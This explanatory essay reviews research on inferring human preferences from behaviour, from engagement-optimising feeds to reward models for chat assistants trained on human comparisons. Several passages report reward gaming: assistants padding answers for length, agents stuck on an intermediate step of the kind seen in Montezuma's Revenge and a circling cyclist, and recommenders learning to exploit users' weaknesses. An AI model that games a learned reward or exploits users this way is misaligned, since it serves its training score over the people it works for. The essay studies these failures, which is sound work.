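Some moreishness can still be worth having, because gripping videos are often better. Suppose v equals 2 + p and q is still 0.8. Her utility is then highest, at 6.5, when p is about 0.55 and she watches about six videos. A platform that maximised viewing would raise p to about 0.9, and she would watch more than fourteen videos for no benefit. Engagement is a good guide to utility when no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable.

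The model assumes that users forecast their own behaviour correctly, so no user loses on average by opening the app. But Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which some people became happier after researchers induced them to give up social media. That is hard to explain if users only open an app that benefits them. Some users, like the naive planner who walked past the donut store, probably expect to stop sooner than they do. They could keep returning to an app that makes them worse off, and the platform would never see the sudden drop.

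### What Twitter users said they wanted

To test whether engagement and preferences diverge, researchers need to measure both for the same items. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured both for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

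Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the personalised timeline, which ranks tweets by engagement. But participants rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The personalised tweets also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies.

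*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common objection to audits of this kind, which is that the algorithm may simply reflect preferences it has learned from users. The ratings partly address this objection because people were judging tweets from their own timelines. But people might have said they didn't want angry political tweets because they thought they shouldn't want them.

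Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by her stated preferences and kept the top ten. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets attacking her side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. But reducing hostility was the researchers' aim, and users hadn't asked for it.

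The re-ranking used only about twenty tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform choosing from millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would be happy to read. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Rushed choices

Engagement can differ from stated preferences for reasons other than impulse. Agan, Davenport and colleagues tested for impulse in *Automating Automaticity* (2023) by varying how much time people had to choose. They asked 981 people to pick four films from a list recommended by strangers. The strangers' names signalled race and gender but were assigned at random, so they carried no information about the films. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and were told that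 this was plenty.

Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for those with more time. But a second experiment, with 753 white men, found no clear preference for their own group in either condition. The estimates were 0.5 points for rushed participants and 0.8 for the rest, so the preference was, if anything, weaker among rushed participants.

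The researchers then trained ranking algorithms on the choices. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the others, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place above. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9, even though the choices showed no clear bias. An algorithm averages over people and films with the same recorded features, which removes much of the random variation, so a tiny difference between groups can move an item several places. That difference may be a real bias too small to detect in the choices, or it may have arisen by chance, so the second experiment is weak evidence that haste makes people more biased.

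Agan and colleagues found a similar pattern on Facebook. They had 662 American users open their News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, and rate how much they wanted to see each of the friends' posts in the first 60 items. Posts by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends, even when the user wanted to see both equally. The users' ratings showed no preference for friends of their own race. In India, where the researchers compared Hindu and Muslim friends, the gap was 1.11 places among 200 users.

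Facebook's suggestions of new friends showed no detectable bias in either country. This fits the theory that automatic behaviour produces more biased rankings, because people report thinking harder about whether to add a friend than about how to react to a post. But the two algorithms differ in many other ways. The researchers also asked how *familiar* each suggested friend was, which is different from how much the user wanted to add them.

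Some preferences for one's own group are more than impulses. Facebook users who stopped to rate posts showed no preference by race, but Twitter users who did the same still favoured their own political side. Platforms would have to check which preferences users keep after reflection, because they can't tell from the speed of a response alone.

### Surveys, breaks and corrections

Surveys are the most direct way to learn when engagement is misleading, and a platform doesn't need many answers if it uses them only for this. For instance, if people's satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming. Agan and colleagues suggest using a small survey to predict, for each type of content, how far clicks overstate or understate what people want, and then correcting the ranking for everyone.

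Even a small survey can be hard to run. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a live news service whose unpaid users rarely responded to its weekly surveys, even though the team tried to keep them short. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trains a video recommender on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and reports that such answers are extremely sparse. People who do answer may also differ from those who don't. A person can be satisfied with each video and still regret spending the evening watching them, so a platform that asks only about single videos could miss the problem the two-self model describes.

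Another remedy is to give the reflective self a chance to intervene. Take the viewer who watches eight moreish videos and ends up with a utility of 2. Suppose that after one video in three, at random, a brief prompt asks whether she wants to continue and always breaks the impulse. This lowers p from 0.75 to 0.5, so she watches six videos and her utility doubles to 4. If many users leave at the prompt, the platform also learns that its content is moreish. But real interruptions take time and can be annoying, so they slightly harm people who were watching because they wanted to.

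A platform could also let people choose in advance, as they do when they order films by post. Momentary impulses have less influence on these choices, but people may pick films that suit the person they would like to be. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of online DVD rentals, *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*. Someone who fills her list with documentaries and never watches them hasn't obviously revealed a truer preference than someone who picks a comedy on the night.

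Any attempt to change users' behaviour also changes the data the algorithm learns from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a content moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. The paper describes this as a backfire, but also suggests that well-designed campaigns could uncover hidden preferences and improve recommendations. We can't tell from the extra engagement alone which happened, for the same reason that eight videos could mean a utility of 8 or of 2.

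A platform that can't survey or interrupt people could try to model their impulses. Agan and colleagues propose comparing more and less automatic behaviours and extrapolating to a fully deliberate choice. Suppose people rate pausing on a post 8 out of 10 for automaticity and commenting 4 out of 10. Suppose also that they pause on posts by friends of their own race 6 percentage points more often than on other posts, and comment on them 4 points more often. A straight line through these figures gives a gap of 2 points for a fully deliberate choice, rated 0, and the platform would treat that gap as a real preference. But if bias falls faster as people think harder, the true gap may be zero. *The Inversion Problem* acknowledges that choosing between such curves requires a mathematical model of automatic behaviour, whereas most psychological theories predict only the direction of an effect.

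These drawbacks matter because ordinary behavioural data are useful too. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that personalised rankings gave shoppers substantially more consumer surplus than a bestseller list, although some gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is the value people get from their purchases beyond what they pay. Economists normally calculate it from choices, so the estimate may count some impulse purchases as benefits. But a bestseller list ignores individual tastes, so probably not all the gains came from exploiting impulses.

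### The danger of learning people's weaknesses

A model of people's impulses can be used to exploit them as well as to correct for them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that picks one video a day for each user from 1,000 options. Five features of each video concern things people enjoy, such as its story and characters. Five more are tricks that hold attention, such as cliffhangers. The probability that a user watches to the end is:

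$$P(\text{watches to the end}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

Here Δ_R is the distance between the video and her preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the tricks it uses and the ones she is susceptible to. She benefits only from the match with her preferences, so her reward is 10 − 100Δ_R², where doing something else is worth zero.

With full information about both, a system that tried to maximise completed videos had a completion rate of about 77% and gave users an average reward of about −2.4. A system that instead picked the video closest to each user's preferences had a completion rate of only 46%, but gave users an average reward of about +3. The zero point is arbitrary. If the alternative activities were worth 3 points less, even the first system would leave people slightly better off than no video, but the gap between the two systems would stay the same.

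Both systems had enough information to serve users well, so the first did worse because of its goal. Among systems that maximised completed videos, the initial data also mattered. One that started with data only on users' preferences did the least harm at first, and one that started with data only on their susceptibility to tricks did the most, although users watched the same number of videos with both. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn preferences directly than to learn people's biases and deduce preferences from their behaviour.

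Methods that infer preferences and biases together can also be used to exploit those biases. The program that inferred that Alice gives in to donuts could help an assistant steer her away from the donut store, but a donut company could use the same inference to decide where to open its next branch. Similarly, a platform that models users' impulses to correct its rankings could use that model to increase viewing when revenue falls, without collecting any new data.

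Learning preferences directly, for instance through surveys, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In the simulation, the system that started with data only on preferences served users worse over time. It was still maximising completed videos, and it gradually learned from those completions which tricks worked.

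## What human ratings of AI answers reward

Developers of chat assistants face much the same problem as designers of a news feed. They want the assistant to give answers that people are glad to have, but much of their evidence is a record of which answers people picked. Raters stop to compare answers, so impulse should matter less than it does with clicks. However, they judge whole answers, and an answer can win for many reasons.

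### One number for every reason

Developers usually begin by training a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. They show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. If y⁺ is the preferred answer to prompt x and y⁻ is the other, the reward model r gives that choice a probability of:

$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-}))}}$$

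This is the logit formula with two options. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If two answers score 3 and 2, the model predicts that people will choose the first 73% of the time. The prediction is the same for scores of 103 and 102, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. The developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly.

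A rater comparing answers may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the reward model receives only the rater's choice. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on a public set of such comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. None reached 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they added four features of each answer (its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how close it was in meaning to the prompt), the best result rose to 0.84. These features improve prediction, but raters may not care about any of them.

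A reward model can also pick the right winner for a bad reason. Some newer reward models write a critique of both answers before naming a winner. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared these critiques with ones written by human raters. Typically 20% to 30% of the correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, and 44% did for one small model. In an example about the French Revolution, the model described both answers as accurate and chose the first for its structure, whereas the human rater had rejected the second for historical errors. Random guessing picks the right winner half the time, so agreement about the winner is weak evidence of agreement about the reasons.

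### A rater who wants accuracy

Suppose a rater wants accurate answers and doesn't care how long they are. In every pair she sees, one answer is accurate and the other contains an error, and one is 100 words longer than the other. She has a minute for each pair. When she can't find the error, she tends to assume that the longer answer is better researched. Her choices (the figures are invented) look like this:

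| The longer answer | How often she picks it |
|---|---|
| Is accurate | 90% |
| Contains the error | 60% |

Suppose her choices imply a value of a for accuracy and l for 100 extra words. The log-odds are a + l = 2.20 for the first kind of pair and l − a = 0.41 for the second, so l ≈ 1.30 and a ≈ 0.90. A reward model that fits her choices perfectly will therefore give more reward for 100 extra words than for accuracy, so an assistant with a wrong answer will gain more by adding 100 words than by correcting it.

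The problem is worse if the reward model can't detect errors either. Suppose the longer answer is the accurate one in 70% of the pairs. Then the longer answer wins 81% of the time, and a reward model that can only use length gives 100 words a weight of 1.45 and accuracy no weight. Length was a fair clue to accuracy in those pairs, but it may stop being one once the assistant starts padding its answers, and the rater will have no easy way to notice.

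A different rater could produce the same percentages without making any mistakes. She spots every error but likes detail so much that she often accepts an error to get it. Her attribute weights really are 1.30 and 0.90, so correcting them would give her answers she likes less. The reward model can't distinguish her from the first rater.

Real reward models pick up shortcuts. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of each of two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. This let them compare how the model performed on the same pair of answers with and without having trained on it. On new pairs, the models relied too heavily on simple features such as length and whether the answer complied with the request. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, the strongest influence was which model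 had written the answer. The reward models had associated the style of popular language models with quality.

### What people said and what they rewarded

PRISM also records what people said they wanted from AI. In late 2023, participants rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that an AI model be helpful, factual, safe and so on. Each then held about six conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people.

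On average, people gave the most importance to helpfulness (90) and factuality (89), and the least to answers that reflected their own values (54). The survey didn't ask about length. Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each answer's text and compared answers to the same prompt, allowing for which model wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen. Length had the strongest association with ratings:

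| Feature of the answer | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.05 |

For comparison, the highest and lowest ratings in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. Later in the conversations, when people rated pairs of answers from a single model, the figure for length was only 1.84. Some of the 5.56 may therefore reflect other differences between models that correlate with length.

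To find out whether people rewarded what they had said was important, Chen and colleagues needed to measure how much of each attribute an answer provided. They did this in three ways:

| Measure | How it works for "factual and informative" | Effect of stated priority |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Counts numbers and capitalised words per 100 words of the answer | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | Combines all twelve features, weighted to predict how factual people found the answers they chose | 0.33 |
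| Attribute profile | Averages how factual other participants found the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

The last column shows how many rating points the weight on an attribute gains when a person ranks that attribute one standard deviation higher among her priorities, averaged over seven attributes. Stated priorities made no difference with text proxies, but with profiles, people who cared more about an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it.

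The profiles contain information about particular attributes, even though models that people find helpful are usually also ones they find factual and creative. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for the wrong attribute, the effect fell from 0.93 (with profiles alone) to about zero, so the profiles don't just identify good models. Part of their advantage may come from averaging many people's judgments, which removes noise that affects a measure of a single answer.

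The text proxies did badly mainly because most of them don't measure the attributes they stand for. The count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer, while the answer's length was more clearly related. A researcher who used only the proxies might have concluded that people don't know what they want.

### Is it a mistake to like long answers?

These results fit the first rater, who wanted accuracy and used length to judge it, and the second rater equally well. The median answer in PRISM was 57 words long, and at that length an extra sentence often contains something the person asked for. People judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, but nobody independently checked the facts, so it's unclear from the data whether they were right.

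People's written feedback suggests that many do want detail. Chen and colleagues searched the feedback for explicit requests and found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, while 7% had asked for shorter ones. The search missed most requests, so the true shares are probably higher. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the requests came from earlier conversations. Someone who asked for shorter answers in all her other conversations would have an estimated length weight about 6 points lower than someone who made no such requests, enough to cancel the average effect. People's priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length.

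Researchers could tell the two raters apart by writing a short and a long version of an answer with the same facts, putting an error in one, and asking people to choose. They could then point out the error and let people choose again. Someone who switches to the accurate answer was probably making a mistake the first time, while someone who keeps the long one despite its error may just like detail. Chen and colleagues recommend varying attributes and surface features separately in this way and checking the attributes independently.

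### Looking for attributes in the choices

A developer can't ask about every attribute that might matter, but she can look for attributes in the choices themselves. One method replaces the single score with several. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, trained a reward model with 20 separate scoring parts, using ordinary choices between pairs of answers. A small network reads the prompt and sets the weight π of each part, and the final score is a weighted average:

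$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

Nobody specifies in advance what each part should score. To find out what it has learned, the researchers look for the pairs in which it contributed most to the difference between the two answers:

$$c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\big|\,r_k(x,y^{+}) - r_k(x,y^{-})\,\big|$$

A part with a weight of 0.6 that separates two answers by 2 points contributes 1.2, while a part with a weight of 0.05 that separates them by 10 points contributes only 0.5. A language model then reads the ten pairs with the largest contributions and describes what they have in common.

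The researchers tested the descriptions on new pairs from Reddit by asking another language model which pairs fitted them. Its judgments correlated at 0.42 with what the parts did, compared with 0.34 or less for three rival methods. Five human annotators also rated these descriptions highest. The reward model picked the preferred answer in 68.6% of pairs, slightly less often than the most accurate rival, at 70.4%. But removing a part changed the model's choice in only about 7% of the pairs where that part mattered most, so a description of one part rarely explains a decision on its own.

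Letting the weights change with the prompt is more realistic than using one fixed set, but a rater may not judge answers by a weighted sum at all. She might reject any answer with a serious error and then prefer the shortest of the rest. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that when preferences are not linear, a model with fixed weights can seriously misrepresent what evaluators want and which criteria matter most to them.

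Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into separate parts, only a few of which are active at once. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, begin by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They subtract one answer's list from the other's, and the autoencoder rewrites the difference as 32 features, about four of which are active for any given pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes it in words, for example "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers estimate how the feature affects the choice:

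$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here z is the difference between the two answers on feature j, and ℓ is their difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps the effect of length from being attributed to the feature. The output is a list of described features, each with its effect on an answer's chance of being preferred.

Movva and colleagues applied this approach to seven datasets. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. Raters in the Anthropic dataset, by contrast, were less likely to pick an answer that complied with a violent or illegal request. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains on contradictory judgments.

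To validate the features, the researchers used them to predict raters' choices and achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Of the written explanations some raters gave for their choices, 60% matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) has a similar aim but produces a short list of written principles, which people can read for signs of bias.

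These methods can find only attributes that vary in the data. If both answers in every pair are polite, the choices can't show whether raters value politeness. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the lists of numbers probably don't capture correctness. For the rater who wants accuracy, their method might well find her apparent taste for length and miss her preference for accuracy.

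### One direction for everyone

So far the methods describe an average rater. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, try to separate what people have in common from what is particular to each of them. They start with choices labelled by person, and with the list of numbers e that an existing reward model computes for each answer. Person u's score for an answer is:

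$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

V contains a few directions in which answers can differ. The weights w̄ apply to everyone, and δ is the difference between a person's weights and w̄. The method produces one shared direction and one for each person, and researchers can compare these with directions for named concepts such as confidence or formatting.

The researchers first tested the method on 60 artificial users, some of whom liked what others disliked. Each user's own direction predicted 91% of that user's new choices, while a single direction for everyone predicted 52%. On real choices from PRISM and Community Alignment, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than a stranger's. To check that PRISM contained enough data, the researchers added a strong artificial preference to it, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could therefore have detected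 large differences of that form between people, but perhaps not small ones.

Chen and colleagues found stable differences between raters in PRISM, especially in the weight they put on length. If that weight follows a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter answer, other things being equal. But six conversations per person are too few to identify them. Estimates from one half of a person's conversations barely correlated with estimates from the other half. Adding personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points from a baseline of 65.8%, while a better model of the average rater improved them by 1.11 points.

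The weight on length also depends on the answers people compare. In the Community Alignment dataset, Eldagla and colleagues found that word count predicted only 50.8% of 66,540 choices, hardly better than chance. One model wrote all the answers, with instructions to express diverse values, so differences in length may have mattered less to readers. A developer who measured the weight in PRISM and subtracted it from a model trained on Community Alignment would be correcting for a length bias that the Community Alignment choices barely show.

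The names of the directions can be unreliable. The researchers gave two language models the same instructions for writing examples of several concepts. Both sets of examples for repetition looked correct, but the directions they produced pointed in somewhat opposite ways. Whether raters seem to like or dislike repetition could therefore depend on which model wrote the examples.

### Taking an attribute out

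A developer who decides that length counts for too much can subtract points for each word. For the rater who wants accuracy, a penalty of 1.30 per 100 words would leave a score based only on accuracy. The right penalty is harder to find in real data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares a fixed penalty with two alternatives: estimating and subtracting the part of the score that depends only on length, and changing the activity of individual neurons linked to unwanted features. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses longer and shorter rewrites of answers to learn how the reward model represents length, then reduces the model's dependence on length without retraining.

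Developers can also correct the choices before training. Movva and colleagues used their feature for refusals to find LMArena votes that favoured harmful answers, then relabelled those votes. A reward model trained on the corrected data did 37% better on a safety test and no worse overall. Many people would agree with the new labels, but the labels came from the researchers' view of what an assistant should refuse, which differed from what the voters had chosen.

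Removing a feature can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The penalties shortened its answers as intended, but also made it express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its results on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so ordinary training didn't cause these side effects.

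One plausible explanation is that caveats and supporting detail make answers longer. Suppose the reward model gives 5 points to a careful answer of 150 tokens and 2 points to a blunt, overconfident one of 50. A penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens reduces the careful answer's score to −1 and the blunt one's to 0, so the blunt one now scores higher. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that surface features tend to occur together, so a model that can no longer gain reward from one may exploit another.

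Developers usually test a correction by scoring a fixed set of existing answers and checking that length no longer affects the score. This can miss the damage, which appears in the new answers that the assistant writes after training with the corrected score. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature or removes too much, even if the testers know the true value of every answer. They surveyed 30 published papers on such corrections, and none reports the evidence needed to rule out these failures. They recommend using the corrected score to train an assistant, or to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness together.

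Even if a correction passed this test, a developer would still need a reason to correct for length. People who asked for more detail would lose something they want, and the developer can't determine from the choices alone how many such people there are.

### Saying or showing

*Should I State or Should I Show?* used lotteries to compare asking people what they want with observing what they choose. Its 267 subjects chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent received a subject's choices, another received the instructions, and each tried to predict 13 new choices by the same subject.

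| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI model wrote from her choices | 73% |
| Her 13 past choices | 74% |

Just two past choices from the harder questions predicted as well as the written instructions. Instructions written by an AI model predicted about as well as the choices themselves, so words can convey this kind of preference. People also misjudged which approach worked better for them. When one agent was more accurate, 56% of people picked it to act for them, a result that could easily come from guessing.

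But if a person makes the same mistake in both rounds, an agent that copies it gets credit for a correct prediction. This matters because learning from choices had the greatest advantage among people whose choices were inconsistent in the way Savage's were. An agent that learned from Savage's original choices would probably have repeated the one he later reversed, while an agent that followed instructions he wrote afterwards might not have.

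People choosing between the lotteries also had unusually good information about their options. The screen showed every prize and probability, along with summary figures such as the average payment. People comparing two AI answers can see how long they are but often can't tell whether they are accurate, so their choices are a less reliable guide to what they want.

Statements about AI answers can help if they are specific. In the PRISM data, adding people's comments about particular answers to a model of their ratings improved its predictions slightly, but adding their stated priorities didn't. Developers can also ask for a reason along with each choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of a mushroom picker who prefers one mushroom for its colour and shape, which suggests that she doesn't care about its weight. In the study of written critiques, Wang, Wang and colleagues gave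 reward models extra credit during training when their critiques matched the main points of a human one. These models picked the winner more accurately than models trained on verdicts alone.

A rater's reason can still rest on a false belief. Chen and colleagues found that people's reasons for choosing an answer closely followed how they perceived it, but had little connection with its measured features. If the rater with a minute per pair says she chose the longer answer because it was accurate, she probably did want accuracy, but the answer may still contain errors. If someone with more time checks the facts and finds one, the developer can reverse her choice in the training data and still respect her preference, provided that a checker can establish accuracy.

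## Pursuing the means or the appearance instead of the attribute

A small error in an inferred preference may do little harm when a system only predicts what people will choose. The same error can do far more harm when the system searches for the highest-scoring option, because the search tends to find the options whose scores are most inflated. For instance, a reward model that slightly overvalues length does more harm once an assistant has learned from it to pad its answers.

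A system can go wrong by pursuing something that people want only as a means to something else, or by giving people the impression that they have what they want without providing it. Either can happen even when the choices the system learned from were sensible.

### A step that becomes the goal

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. But if she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

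Serving too many vegetables is a fairly mild failure. Marklund and colleagues show that the same confusion can lead to the worst possible outcome, using a decision process with only three states. To make it concrete, imagine a researcher who lives on grants (the story and its numbers are invented):

| State | Name in the model | True reward per week |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a suitable call | Common state | 0 |
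| Writing an application | Instrumental goal | −1 |
| Winning the grant | Terminal goal | 100 |

Each week her assistant can move on or stay put. While she waits, moving on succeeds with probability ε = 1%, because calls are rare. Moving on from the application always leads to the grant, and after the grant she goes back to waiting. The aim is to maximize the long-run average reward per week.

An assistant that always moves on gives her about 100 weeks of waiting, one of writing and one with a grant. She earns 99 points in 102 weeks, or 0.97 a week. The worst an assistant can do is start an application and never finish it, which loses her a point every week.

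Suppose the assistant has inferred every reward correctly except one. Because applications lead to grants, it credits a week of writing with 5 points instead of −1. With these rewards, finishing applications earns 105 points in 102 weeks, or 1.03 a week, while working on one application indefinitely earns 5 a week, so the assistant never finishes the application. Any credit above 0.99 points, about 1% of the value of the grant, would have had the same effect.

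Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as a mixture of reward and value:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Here r is the true reward and V\* is the value of a state, which also includes what the best course of action will earn afterwards, relative to the long-run average. The degree of confusion, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. If we set the value of waiting to zero, writing an application is worth 97.1, nearly as much as the grant's 99.0, because the grant is certain to follow. A mixture with only 3% value gives the application 1.9 points, which is enough to trap the assistant.

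Marklund and colleagues prove that however small β is, the assistant will do as badly as possible if the final reward is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof requires ε to be below β/3 and the final reward to be above 9/β². For a mixture with 10% value, ε must be below 3.3% and the reward above 900. Less extreme numbers can also be enough, as in the grant example.

The theorem covers only this three-state process, but the researchers point to two properties that probably make other situations dangerous: high-reward states are hard to revisit, and some state with a high value but a poor reward is easy to stay in. Without these properties, the grant example is much safer. If a call opened every other week on average, the assistant would stay with the application only if it credited writing with more than 33 points. If applications closed after a week, the assistant couldn't stay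 with one at all.

### How comparisons produce the error

Ordinary training data can cause this confusion. Suppose a person compares two short clips of the assistant, one ending with a grant application under way and the other with more waiting. She prefers the first because she expects the application to lead to a grant. The standard choice model adds up only the rewards within each clip, so it can explain her preference only by assigning reward to the application itself.

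Marklund and colleagues prove that this method learns value instead of reward when given unlimited comparisons of single steps that cover every state. In the grant example, the assistant would get stuck whenever the grant was worth more than about 1.01 points. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues expect that to be harmful too.

In a 2018 study, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward function learned from people. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Hand-written rewards have caused similar problems. In 1998, two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination without arriving.

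Outside games, Marklund and colleagues offer only hypothetical cases. One is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing her hands for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A system that gets credit for each short success, and none after the patient recovers and leaves, might never ask for more than a minute. The company selling it would probably notice and fix this, but the system might then get stuck at some other step.

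Designers who write a reward by hand can avoid this problem by giving a bonus for progress and subtracting it if the system retreats or moves on. The imaginary bonus at the river in the commuting example worked this way. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to construct such bonuses without changing which behaviour is best.

For rewards learned from comparisons, Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a different choice model, which scores a clip h by:

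$$\text{score}(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T)$$

The last term is the value of the state in which the clip ends. An algorithm can learn r and V separately from the same choices, so it can attribute a preference for the unfinished application to what the person expects to follow. But if she overestimates her chance of a grant, her choices will make applying look more valuable than it is, and the algorithm needs some way to tell whether she is optimistic or enjoys paperwork. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating r and V perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example even a slight confusion between them can be enough to make an algorithm pursue the means instead of the attribute.

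### Predicting values from other values

Knowing that people want many things as means can also help a system learn what they want. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people never get a chance to show how they feel about most outcomes. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens health and bodily integrity, which nearly everyone values.

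He argues that a system could make the same kind of inference at scale. If it knew a person's basic values and what she believes leads to what, it could predict how she would value an outcome that nobody has ever experienced. His formula for the value of an outcome o is:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

r(o) is how much she values the outcome o for its own sake. Each impact is the difference she expects o to make to some other outcome x she cares about.

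His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the vaccine will lower her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 10 points to 4, so the vaccination is worth 6 points to her even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

An algorithm whose only data was a woman's visit to a clinic for a flu vaccine might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It could then predict further visits, but it would have no basis for predicting that she would avoid a feverish colleague. An algorithm that inferred her wish to avoid the flu could predict both, and wouldn't recommend a vaccine that had stopped working.

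The formula uses Miriam's own beliefs. If she thinks the vaccine is useless, it correctly predicts that she won't get it, but a system meant to protect her from the flu should use the true risks. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who smokes only because he thinks it has little effect on his health, and leaves open which beliefs a system should follow. By the definition used for the drug plans, the smoker is making a mistake.

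### Values with no further reason

The term r(o) is harder to learn. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain. A system can't derive a value like this from the man's other values, so the method's usefulness depends on how many such values people have.

De Font-Reaulx considers it empirically implausible that pleasure and pain are the only two underlying attributes people care about. His list of things people value includes freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Someone who will never see a tiger may want tigers to survive and have no further reason to give. A system with complete information about her health, her income and the ecology of Asian forests could not infer this preference. It would have to ask her, observe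 a donation or guess from what similar people want. De Font-Reaulx considers such guesses unreliable for outcomes without precedent.

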